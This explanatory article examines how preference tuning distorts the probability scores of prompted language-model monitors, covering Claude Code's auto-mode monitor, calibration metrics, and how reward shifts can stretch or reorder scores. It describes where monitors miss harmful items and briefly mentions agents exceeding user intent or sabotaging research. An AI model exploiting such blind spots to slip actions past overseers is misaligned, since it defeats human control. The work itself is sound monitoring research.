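# Whether preference tuning degrades the probability outputs that AI monitors rely on

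## How a language model scores a text as a monitor, and how the scores are judged

A monitor is a model that reads another system's inputs, outputs or actions and scores how likely they are to be harmful or unwanted. Companies run monitors over chat messages to catch people who want help with a weapon or a fraud, and over the transcripts of AI agents to catch actions such as deleting files without being asked. Many of these monitors are ordinary chat models. The operator gives the model a text and a set of criteria, asks whether the text meets them, and reads the answer as a probability.

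The score may be a poor estimate of the probability that a text is harmful. A language model that has only learned to predict text tends to give probabilities that match observed frequencies fairly well, but the later training that turns it into a helpful chat model often distorts them. How much this hurts a monitor depends on whether the operator needs an accurate probability or only needs harmful texts to score above harmless ones.

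### From base model to chat model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Developers first train the model to predict each next token in a huge body of text. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues the text it is given, so if someone types a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, as an exam paper would.

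Next, in instruction tuning, developers collect example requests with good replies and train the model to predict those replies, so that it learns to follow requests. Preference tuning then moves the model toward replies that people prefer, or that a reward model imitating people's choices scores highly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to human comparisons between replies, have the language model write replies, and train it to make high-reward replies more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model and uses pairs of replies to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one.

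Many recent models go through one more stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Developers give the model maths problems with known results, or programming tasks with tests, and reward it when its final answer passes. Models trained this way usually write out long reasoning before they answer.

A tuned model is one that has gone through instruction tuning, preference tuning or both. The usual examples are the chat models that companies sell.

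### Prompted monitors in use

*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) describes two main jobs for monitors. Misuse classifiers check user requests for harmful intent, and AI control monitors check for dangerous actions by the AI itself, such as sabotaging the research it is supposed to help with. For either job, the operator can fine-tune a language model to sort texts into safe and unsafe, which gives a guard model, or prompt a general model without training it on labelled examples, which gives a zero-shot monitor. Prompting is common because it needs no special training data. Martin and Roger's examples include OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents.

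The monitor in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is unusually well documented. By default, Claude Code asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files, and users accepted 93% of the requests. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a monitor that decides on these requests in the user's place. The monitor is a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 and works in two stages. In the first stage, the model is instructed to err on the side of blocking and answers with a single token, yes to block or no to allow. If the answer is yes, the system runs the same prompt again with a different final instruction, and the model reasons before it decides.

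On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and the full pipeline blocked 0.4%. But the full pipeline also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. Both figures are rough because there were so few cases. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and hands over to a person.

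In August 2026 Anthropic made this monitor the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom was shown one planted dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code, so they probably had less reason to be careful than real users would, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

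Both stages of the Claude Code monitor output a yes or a no, and Anthropic adjusts how cautious the first stage is by changing the wording of its prompt. An operator needs a numerical score for finer control, or to rank a million transcripts and have staff read the worst hundred.

### Five ways to get a number

The cheapest is the one-token score. The operator asks for a one-word verdict and, whatever word the model would have picked, reads the probabilities of the two verdict tokens:

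$$s = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

The log-odds, the logarithm of $s/(1-s)$, are often easier to work with. For a one-token score they equal $\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$, the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%, log-odds of 3 to about 95%, and log-odds of 10 to 99.995%. Martin and Roger use the tokens "1" and "0" as verdicts. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) have models judge whether a maths answer is correct, and they first add up the probabilities of all the tokens that spell each verdict.

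The formula ignores any probability that the model places on other tokens. Suppose "yes" has probability 0.03 and "no" has 0.01, with the other 0.96 on words that would begin an explanation or a refusal. The score is 0.75, the same as if the model had put 0.75 on "yes" and 0.25 on "no". Other tokens can take a substantial share of the probability in practice. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested seven models that read images and text on two safety benchmarks, with prompts that all required the verdict as the first token. In ten of the fourteen pairings of model and benchmark, the two verdict tokens held more than 90% of the probability on average. In the worst pairing, Llama 3.2 on HoliSafe-Bench, they held 58.8%. An operator should probably record the two tokens' combined probability alongside the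 score, which can be done without running the model again.

To compute P(True), the operator asks the model for a verdict, then shows it that verdict, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of "true" against "false". P(True) measures the model's confidence in its verdict, so if the verdict was "harmless", the harm score is one minus P(True).

A third way is to have the model write its confidence as text, which researchers call verbalized confidence. Martin and Roger ask for a whole number from 0 to 100, with bands that run from "clean" to "problematic". This works even when a provider hides the token probabilities. The score can take at most 101 values, and a model may use only a few of them.

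Repeated sampling also works from text alone. The operator runs the same prompt several times with some randomness and takes the share of "harmful" verdicts as the probability. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agent transcripts that break off before the misdeed, estimates probabilities this way. Ten samples allow only eleven values and poorly separate probabilities near 0 or 1, where a confident monitor's scores fall. A text that the model would call harmful 99% of the time gets ten "harmful" verdicts out of ten about nine times in ten, so it usually ties with a text at 99.9%. When the model does not reason first, sampling takes several runs to approximate a number that the token probabilities give directly.

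Last, the operator can let the model reason first and read the verdict afterwards. Reasoning often improves the verdict, as it did for the false alarms in Claude Code. But the reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the model reaches the verdict token, so the token's probability mostly reflects how clearly the reasoning pointed one way. Martin and Roger hold that this probability no longer reflects confidence, so they ask for a written score from 0 to 100 after the reasoning. The operator can still use the one-token readout, but its scores tend toward saturation, meaning that they pile up at or near the ends of the scale and many items tie.

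### Calibration

A monitor is calibrated if about 80% of the texts it scores at 80% are harmful, and likewise at every other level. Work on question answering applies the same idea to correctness, so a model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at other levels. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines the usual measures for correctness, and all of them also apply to a monitor's scores.

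Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of predictions across all bins. If the scores in a bin average 85% but only 60% of its texts are harmful, the gap is 25 points. If that bin holds a tenth of all texts, it adds 2.5 points to the total. The result depends on the choice of bins, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify that choice.

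A bigger problem is that a useless monitor can have an excellent ECE. Weng and colleagues included a monitor that ignores its input and always returns 0.403, the share of unsafe images in their training data. Its ECE was 0.022 on one benchmark and 0.027 on the other, because the ECE of a constant score is the distance between that score and the share of unsafe images in the test data. Their scores averaged over fifteen prompts do carry information, but had worse ECEs of 0.109 and 0.163.

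The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Only the true probabilities minimize the expected score, so it rewards a monitor both for being calibrated and for telling texts apart. This makes it harder to game than ECE but also harder to interpret, since a bad score may come from poor calibration or from failing to tell texts apart.

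Measures of probability quality can even favour a monitor that ranks inputs backwards. Weng and colleagues chose the best of fifteen prompts for each model by negative log-likelihood, which averages the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label and so penalises confident mistakes very heavily. For two of the seven models, the chosen prompt ranked safe inputs above unsafe ones more often than not. It was chosen because its many mistakes were less confident than those of the other prompts.

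### Ranking, and recall at a low false positive rate

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets 0.5. The curve plots the share of harmful items caught against the share of harmless items flagged as the threshold changes.

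Real models can do well on calibration but not on ranking, or the reverse, depending largely on how the score is read. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compares several readouts on the same open-weight models over five text-classification tasks, including topic, customer-intent and fact-checking tasks. None of the tasks concerns harm. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates a model's right labels from its wrong ones. The averages below cover nine models.

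| Readout in Cook and Song | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
| Written percentage | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Written grade on a five-step scale | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| P(True) | 0.741 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Token probabilities of the label | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |

The five-step grade, which runs from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", has the best calibration in the table but one of the worst rankings. Anyone choosing a readout by ECE would pick it and lose much of the ability to tell a doubtful label from a sound one. Cook and Song attribute the weak ranking mostly to the coarse scale. The ten samples did poorly partly because Cook and Song drew them at a temperature of 0.5. For a choice between two words, this doubles the log-odds before each draw, so it is even more common for all ten samples to agree.

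Even AUROC can overstate how useful a monitor is, because harm is rare. *PreAct-Bench* gives the example of a monitor that catches 90% of malicious queries and clears 90% of harmless ones, when 8 queries in 100 are malicious. Out of 100 queries, it flags about 7 of the 8 malicious ones and about 9 of the 92 harmless ones, so only 44% of its flags are correct. If one query in a thousand were malicious, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. An operator therefore fixes the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, at a level the reviewers can handle, and measures recall, the share of harmful items that the monitor catches at that setting.

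A high AUROC does not guarantee good recall there. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) studied monitors that read an agent's internal activations. On one dataset the monitor had an AUROC of 0.957, and with a threshold set to keep false positives within 5% it caught 64% of the bad cases. Gulati and Wunder show exactly where the slack comes from. Let reviewers read the highest-scoring fraction $m$ of all items, let $R(m)$ be the share of harmful items among what they read, out of all harmful items, and let $\pi$ be the share of items that are harmful. Then

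$$\int_0^1 R(m)\,dm = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{AUROC}$$

AUROC is, up to constants, recall averaged over every possible review budget, so a budget of 80% counts as much as a budget of 5%. Gulati and Wunder state this for a judge that looks for wrong answers; for a monitor, harmful items take the place of errors. In one of their settings, AUROC could not separate two scores for the same answers, yet reviewers who read only 5% of the answers would find 9.3 percentage points more of the errors using one score than using the other. For very strong monitors, Martin and Roger measure the area under the ROC curve only between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, with that axis on a logarithmic scale.

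### What a change of scale leaves alone

If tuning multiplied every log-odds by 5, so that 1 became 5 and −2 became −10, the probabilities would be badly wrong. The ranking would not change, nor would anything that depends only on the ranking.

Suppose every score is transformed by a strictly increasing function $f$, so that $a > b$ exactly when $f(a) > f(b)$. The items with scores above a threshold $t$ are then the same items whose transformed scores are above $f(t)$. Every pair of recall and false positive rate that was possible with the old scores can therefore be reached with the transformed scores, at a different threshold. An operator can recover the old performance by refitting the threshold on labelled data, without knowing $f$. For the same reason, temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by one fitted number, cannot improve a monitor's AUROC.

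Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC as less useful for deployment than calibration, since it does not show whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. Gulati and Wunder point out that a team with a fixed capacity, say two hundred transcripts a day, will read the same two hundred after any strictly increasing change to the scores, so calibration does not matter to that team. They are right about such teams, and plenty of monitoring works that way. The disagreement is over how often deployments have a fixed capacity or good labels.

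A small example shows what a distortion changes and what it leaves unchanged. Four harmless texts have log-odds of −4, −2, −1 and 0, and four harmful ones have −0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The right half of the table shows each log-odds multiplied by 5, with 10 then added. This roughly imitates a tuned model that has become more extreme and more likely to answer "yes".

| Text | Log-odds | Probability | New log-odds | New probability |
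|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −4 | 2% | −10 | 0% |
| Harmless | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| Harmless | −1 | 27% | 5 | 99% |
| Harmless | 0 | 50% | 10 | 100% |
| Harmful | −0.5 | 38% | 7.5 | 100% |
| Harmful | 1 | 73% | 15 | 100% |
| Harmful | 2 | 88% | 20 | 100% |
| Harmful | 3 | 95% | 25 | 100% |

There are sixteen pairs of one harmful and one harmless text. Under the original scores, the harmful text ranks higher in fifteen of them, so AUROC is 15/16. In the remaining pair, the harmful text scores −0.5 and the harmless text scores 0. A threshold just above 0 catches three of the four harmful texts with no false positives, so recall is 75%. The new log-odds give the same results, with the threshold just above 10.

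The probabilities have become less accurate. The Brier score rises from 0.10 to 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% for every text. An operator who flags every text scored above 50% used to flag three of the four harmful texts and no harmless ones, and now flags all four harmful texts and two of the four harmless ones. Refitting the threshold removes the effect on the flags but leaves the probabilities wrong.

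Storing the new scores as whole percentages, as in the last column, puts all four harmful texts and one harmless text at 100%. Each harmful text scores above three harmless ones and ties with the fourth, so AUROC falls only slightly, to 14/16. But no threshold can now separate the harmful texts from the harmless one at 100%, so recall with no false positives falls from 75% to zero. This loss of resolution required both the stretching and the rounding, since rounding the original probabilities to whole percentages leaves them all distinct.

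When log-odds are available, an operator can easily avoid losing resolution by storing them instead of percentages. The five texts at 100% in the last column have log-odds of 7.5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, so they can still be told apart. Rounding can also happen unintentionally. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the largest value below 1 is about 0.996, so anything above 99.8% becomes exactly 1. With a written score or a count of ten samples, however, there are no finer numbers to recover.

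The worst case is when training changes the order of the scores. Suppose it moves the harmful text that scored 1 down to −3, below three of the harmless texts. AUROC drops to 12/16 and recall with no false positives drops to 50%. No increasing function of the scores can restore the text's rank, because it would keep the scores in the same order. The operator needs new information, from a different prompt, a different model or more training.

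Refitting a threshold works only if the labelled data resemble the traffic. Weng and colleagues set thresholds to keep false positives within 5% on the training data of one benchmark, then applied them to the other. The average false positive rate exceeded 5% for every kind of score they tried, including the calibrated ones. Low false positive targets also require many harmless examples. With a thousand examples, a rate of 0.1% is a single text, so the threshold depends on whichever text that happens to be.

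### When the probability itself matters

New monitors often start without labelled data. Nobody may have collected examples of an agent sabotaging a particular codebase, for instance, so the operator picks a round number such as 50% or 90% as the threshold. That choice makes sense only if the scores are roughly calibrated for the traffic being monitored. An operator with plenty of unlabelled traffic can instead flag the top 1% of scores, which requires only the ranking. This limits how many texts need review, but the operator still doesn't know whether most of them are harmful.

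Calibration on the traffic a monitor actually sees is a strict requirement, because it depends on how common harm is in that traffic. A monitor calibrated on a test set where half the texts are harmful might score a text at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. In traffic where one text in a hundred is harmful, the prior odds of harm are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for this text fall by a factor of 99, to 1 to 11, or about 8%. This assumes that harmful and harmless texts look the same in both places and only the mix differs. In log-odds, the correction subtracts 4.6 from every score. The ranking of texts stays the same, but a cutoff at an uncorrected score of 50% now flags texts with as little as a 1% chance of being harmful.

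Decisions by expected cost need the probability as well. If a missed harm costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and a false alarm costs $C_{\text{alarm}}$, flagging a text with probability $p$ of harm is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for review is 1%, so a text with a true 5% chance of being harmful should go to review. But if tuning has multiplied the log-odds by five, the monitor gives that text a probability of about 0.00004%, and nobody reviews it. Overconfidence like this does the most damage when one kind of error is much worse than the other, as is usually the case in safety work.

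Deferral, the handing over of hard cases to a person or a stronger model, sometimes needs only a ranking and sometimes needs a probability. A ranking is enough when the number of cases to hand over is fixed. In *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, Nguyen (2026) had small models answer exam questions and sent the least confident 20% of answers to a large model, which raised accuracy from 35.8% to 45.3%. Most of that gain came from the large model's higher accuracy of 78.7%, since sending a random 20% would have reached about 44.4%. If each handover has a price and there is no fixed quota, the operator needs a probability to weigh that price against the chance that the first model's verdict is wrong. A person who receives the case will also look at the probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research in which people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and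 to double-check right ones that sound hesitant.

Combining monitors may be the case that operators most easily overlook. The invariance argument applies to one score at a time and fails when two scores are added. If two monitors pick up independent evidence, and harmful and harmless texts are equally common, the correct way to combine them is to add their log-odds. If one monitor gives −3 and the other gives 1, the sum is −2, a 12% chance of harm. Multiplying the second monitor's log-odds by five raises the sum to 2, an 88% chance. Each monitor still ranks texts as before, but the ranking by the sum has changed because the overconfident monitor now outweighs the other.

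In Nguyen's results, averaging all the signals worked much worse than using the best one alone. The best signal, the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer, reached an AUROC of 0.714 on a Qwen model, while a plain average of all the signals reached 0.523, close to chance. Nguyen attributes this to the weakness of the other signals, which is surely a large part of the explanation. But Nguyen had also put the log-probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1 by passing them through a fixed increasing curve. Nguyen correctly notes that the constants in the curve don't affect the AUROC of that signal. However, they do affect the average, because they determine how much the best signal counts in it.

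## Why pretraining calibrates probabilities and preference tuning can undo it

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to lower its average log loss over the training text. The log loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 at a probability of 90%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%.

Suppose that after a certain kind of question the next word is "yes" 60% of the time and "no" otherwise, and that nothing in the text helps to tell the cases apart. If the model gives "yes" a probability of $p$, its average loss is

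$$L(p) = -0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$$

The derivative, $-0.6/p + 0.4/(1-p)$, is zero only at $p = 0.6$, where the loss is 0.673. The loss rises to 0.696 at $p = 0.7$ and 1.848 at $p = 0.99$. The same calculation works for any frequency, so log loss is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. Statisticians call the extra loss from wrong probabilities the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's, which is zero only when the two match.

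Now suppose training gives the model one point when the word it picks is right and nothing when it is wrong. The expected reward is $0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$, which keeps rising until $p$ reaches 1. The model does best by always answering "yes", although that answer is wrong 40% of the time. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) traces the overconfidence of reward-trained models to this difference in objectives.

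Reinforcement learning can also use a reward that favours accurate probabilities. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards on small Qwen and Gemma models. Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence, while rewards based on the Brier score, which a model also optimizes by reporting true probabilities, produced well-calibrated models.

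### Calibration without a perfect model

The log loss calculation describes a model with the lowest possible loss, which no real model reaches. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) proved in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a much weaker condition is enough for calibration. They group a model's possible answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The model's confidence is the total probability of the most likely group, and the model is calibrated if this confidence matches how often that answer is right.

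We can adjust a model's probabilities by choosing a number $\tau$ between −1 and 1 for each level of confidence, multiplying the probability of every answer in the top group by $e^{\tau}$, and rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. For example, an adjustment might lower confidence to 60% whenever it is 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no such adjustment lowers its log loss on them.

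The proof uses a short calculation. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but only 60% accurate, raising the log-odds of its top answers by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes the average loss by about $\varepsilon(0.70 - 0.60)$, so lowering the log-odds slightly reduces the loss. In general, the rate of change is confidence minus accuracy, so some small adjustment lowers the loss unless the two are equal at every confidence level. When they are equal, larger adjustments cannot help either, because log loss is convex in the log-odds (its curve bends upward everywhere). A more general version of the theorem covers models that are only nearly calibrated.

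This equivalence is fully proved, but it leaves open whether real base models are calibrated. For that, Nakkiran and colleagues need two further steps, and both are conjectures with partial support:

- Pretraining leaves no improvement that the model could easily have learned. Earlier work proved a related result for simpler neural networks. The assumption is fairly weak, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible one.
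- The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small circuit could compute the adjusted token probabilities from the original ones and the model's running confidence in its top answer. This shows that a model could represent the adjustment, which is less than showing that training would find it.

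A one-token verdict is an easy case for the second conjecture, because the model's confidence is already in the first token's probabilities. The training data are a bigger problem for monitors, because the argument applies to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Web pages rarely contain an agent's transcript followed by a correct verdict under an operator's criteria, so a base model used as a monitor might be poorly calibrated even if the theory is right.

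A monitor also needs a calibrated probability of harm, which is a stricter requirement than calibration of the top answer. Suppose a monitor has 80% confidence in each of its verdicts, and that half of them are "harmful" and half "harmless". If 70% of the "harmful" verdicts and 90% of the "harmless" ones are right, then 80% are right overall, and its top answers are calibrated. But only 70% of the texts it scores at 80% for harm are harmful, and only 10% of those it scores at 20%. The general theorem covers the stricter requirement too, provided that the adjustments can treat "yes" and "no" separately.

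### Tests on base and tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. For each question they drew 50 answers, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They asked the models for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or reasoning followed by an answer.

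Nearly all the base models, including some with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning. Phrasing the answer as a sentence made little difference. Accuracy and calibration error were uncorrelated among these models, so a weak base model gave wrong answers but with suitably low confidence. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

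Comparing base models with tuned ones doesn't show which stage of tuning causes miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with two versions tuned from it, one with supervised instruction tuning alone and one with DPO as well. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since instruction tuning uses log loss and DPO doesn't apply log loss to the answers themselves. However, the comparison covers only one family of models.

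*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023), an earlier study, found a similar pattern. Training on preference data raised confidence whether or not accuracy improved, while a supervised version of Mistral kept the base model's calibration. No other tuned model in the study did, so instruction tuning doesn't always preserve calibration. One possible reason is overtraining. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of image classifiers often keep training after the loss on new data starts to rise, because accuracy is still improving, and that this can leave the classifier overconfident. Several passes over a small set of example replies could do the same to a language model.

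Reasoning also broke calibration, even in base models. On maths problems, base models that were calibrated when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first. Confidence here is the share of 50 reasoned answers that agree. If 30 agree and the others are scattered, confidence is 60%, but the most common answer is almost always right. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and overconfident on a harder set.

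The theory predicts poor calibration when a model reasons before answering, because the model usually can't tell what its final answer will be until it has worked through the problem. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to five Qwen base models on GSM8K to predict the distribution of each model's own final answers directly from the question. Models tended to be poorly calibrated where the add-ons did poorly, which happened when the models reasoned first and when the smallest model answered in sentences. The experiment doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so an operator could in principle use it to guess where a base model's confidence is unreliable. All these results concern agreement among many reasoned answers, which is a different quantity from the probability of a verdict token after a single chain of reasoning.

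### How a reward moves the log-odds

Preference tuning replaces log loss with a reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) note in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a model trained only to maximize expected reward should put all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly. Developers counter this by penalizing the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the instruction-tuned model from which training starts.

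Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model gives reply $y$ to some prompt, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the reference model's probability, and $r(y)$ the reward. Training tries to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence between the model and the reference, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it counts. To find the best $\pi$, define a new distribution

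$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ and substituting it into $J$ makes the reward terms cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the objective is highest when the remaining KL divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The ideal tuned model therefore multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

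*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same optimum and rearranges it to express the reward through the model's own probabilities, so DPO needs no separate reward model. If training succeeds, RLHF and DPO both reach this optimum.

For a monitor with the two possible replies "yes" and "no", $Z$ cancels from the odds:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(\text{yes})}{\pi^*(\text{no})} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{yes})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{no})} + \frac{r(\text{yes}) - r(\text{no})}{\beta}$$

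The log-odds move by the reward difference divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward difference of 0.3, the shift is 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20. A score of 0.05 becomes 0.51, and a score of 0.50 becomes 0.95. An operator who flags every text scored above 0.50 would now flag texts to which the reference model gave only a 0.05 probability of harm.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, a shift of 3 would come from finding something in the text that is 20 times as likely in harmful text as in harmless text. In preference tuning, the shift comes from which answers earn more reward, and that may have nothing to do with the text.

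The shift is very sensitive to $\beta$. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reward difference of 0.1 with $\beta = 0.001$, a value it describes as common. The log-odds then move by 100, which multiplies the odds by more than $10^{43}$.

### Constant shifts, stretching and shifts that depend on the text

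The effect on a monitor depends on how the reward difference varies from text to text. Write $\ell(x)$ for the reference model's log-odds on text $x$. A simple description of the tuned log-odds is

$$\ell'(x) = a\,\ell(x) + b + c(x)$$

where $a$ stretches the scale, $b$ is the same for every text, and $c(x)$ depends on the content in some other way. The table shows each of these changes on its own for four invented texts. In the last column, the reward favours "no" for fiction.

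| Text | Before tuning | Constant shift of +3 | Log-odds times 5 | Shift of −3 for fiction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a recipe | 5% | 51% | 0.00004% | 5% |
| Question about picking locks | 27% | 88% | 0.7% | 27% |
| Request for a stranger's address | 50% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Story with working bomb instructions | 73% | 98% | 99% | 12% |

If the reward favors one verdict by the same amount whatever the text, for instance because raters like caution, tuning shifts all the log-odds by a constant. A change in how common harm is would shift the correct log-odds in the same way. After a shift of 3, a monitor that was calibrated before gives scores suited to traffic in which the odds of harm are 20 times as high. The ranking stays the same, and moving the threshold restores the old decisions. A shift of 100 could still lose information through rounding. Between 64 and 128, the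 bfloat16 number format can store only multiples of 0.5, so texts with original log-odds of 0.1 and 0.2 would both be stored as 100.

Rewarding correct verdicts can stretch the log-odds. Suppose a correct verdict gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and that a text is harmful with probability $q$ given everything the model can infer from it. The expected reward is $q$ for "yes" and $1-q$ for "no", so tuning shifts the log-odds of "yes" by $(2q-1)/\beta$. If the reference model already gives the right probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, then 50% stays at 50%, 60% becomes 92%, 70% becomes 99% and 40% becomes 8%. Near 50%, this multiplies the log-odds by about six. Texts keep their ranking because both the original log-odds and the shift rise with $q$.

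A preference for familiar text would also increase the size of the log-odds. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people who rate replies systematically favour familiar wording. If the reward therefore contains a term $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the formula multiplies the log-odds by $1 + \alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, they grow fivefold. Zhang and colleagues were explaining why chat models give such similar replies to open-ended requests, and it is a guess that the same preference affects one-word verdicts.

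A shift that depends on the text can do more serious damage because it can change the ranking. In the table, the story with bomb instructions drops from first place to third, and no change of threshold or scale can return it to first. The size of $c(x)$ relative to $a$ determines how much the ranking changes, because ranking by $a\,\ell(x) + c(x)$ is the same as ranking by $\ell(x) + c(x)/a$. If nothing stretches the scale, $a$ stays at 1 while $c(x)$ grows as $\beta$ shrinks, so the ranking increasingly follows the reward rather than what the model learned in pretraining.

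Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, could plausibly cause such shifts, since the favoured verdict would depend on what the user seems to want. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an attempt to produce miscalibration by rewarding sycophantic answers. After two passes of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, ECE was only 0.006 higher than in the starting model, and the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.38$). Despite the paper's title, the experiment doesn't show a collapse, and it provides little evidence about ranking.

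### Preference collapse

The formula also shows how tuning can turn a mild preference into near certainty. Reward models usually treat the reward difference between two replies as the log-odds that a person prefers the first. If the difference is 0.3, 57% of people prefer the first reply. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that is equally likely to give either reply, the tuned model gives the first rather than the second 95% of the time.

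Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form preference collapse, in which the tuned model virtually ignores minority preferences. In their simplest example, 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% prefer the other. Maximizing the reward without a penalty produces a model that always gives the first reply. With the penalty and a reference model that gives both replies equal probability, the tuned model gives the first reply 60% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.01$.

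Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the reference model. Even with a perfect reward model and $\beta = 1$, where the reward alone would reproduce people's preferences exactly, the tuned model multiplies the odds implied by those preferences by the reference model's odds. If 70% of people prefer a reply to which the reference model assigns 90% probability, the tuned model assigns it 95%. If the reference model assigns a reply 99% probability but only 30% of people prefer it, the tuned model assigns it about 98%.

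In their experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference probabilities for pairs of replies were often close to 0 or 1. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since each extra token multiplies a reply's probability by another number below 1. This cause is absent when both replies are single-word verdicts, so a monitor's reference log-odds may be less extreme than those for long replies, and the reward would have more influence over the result.

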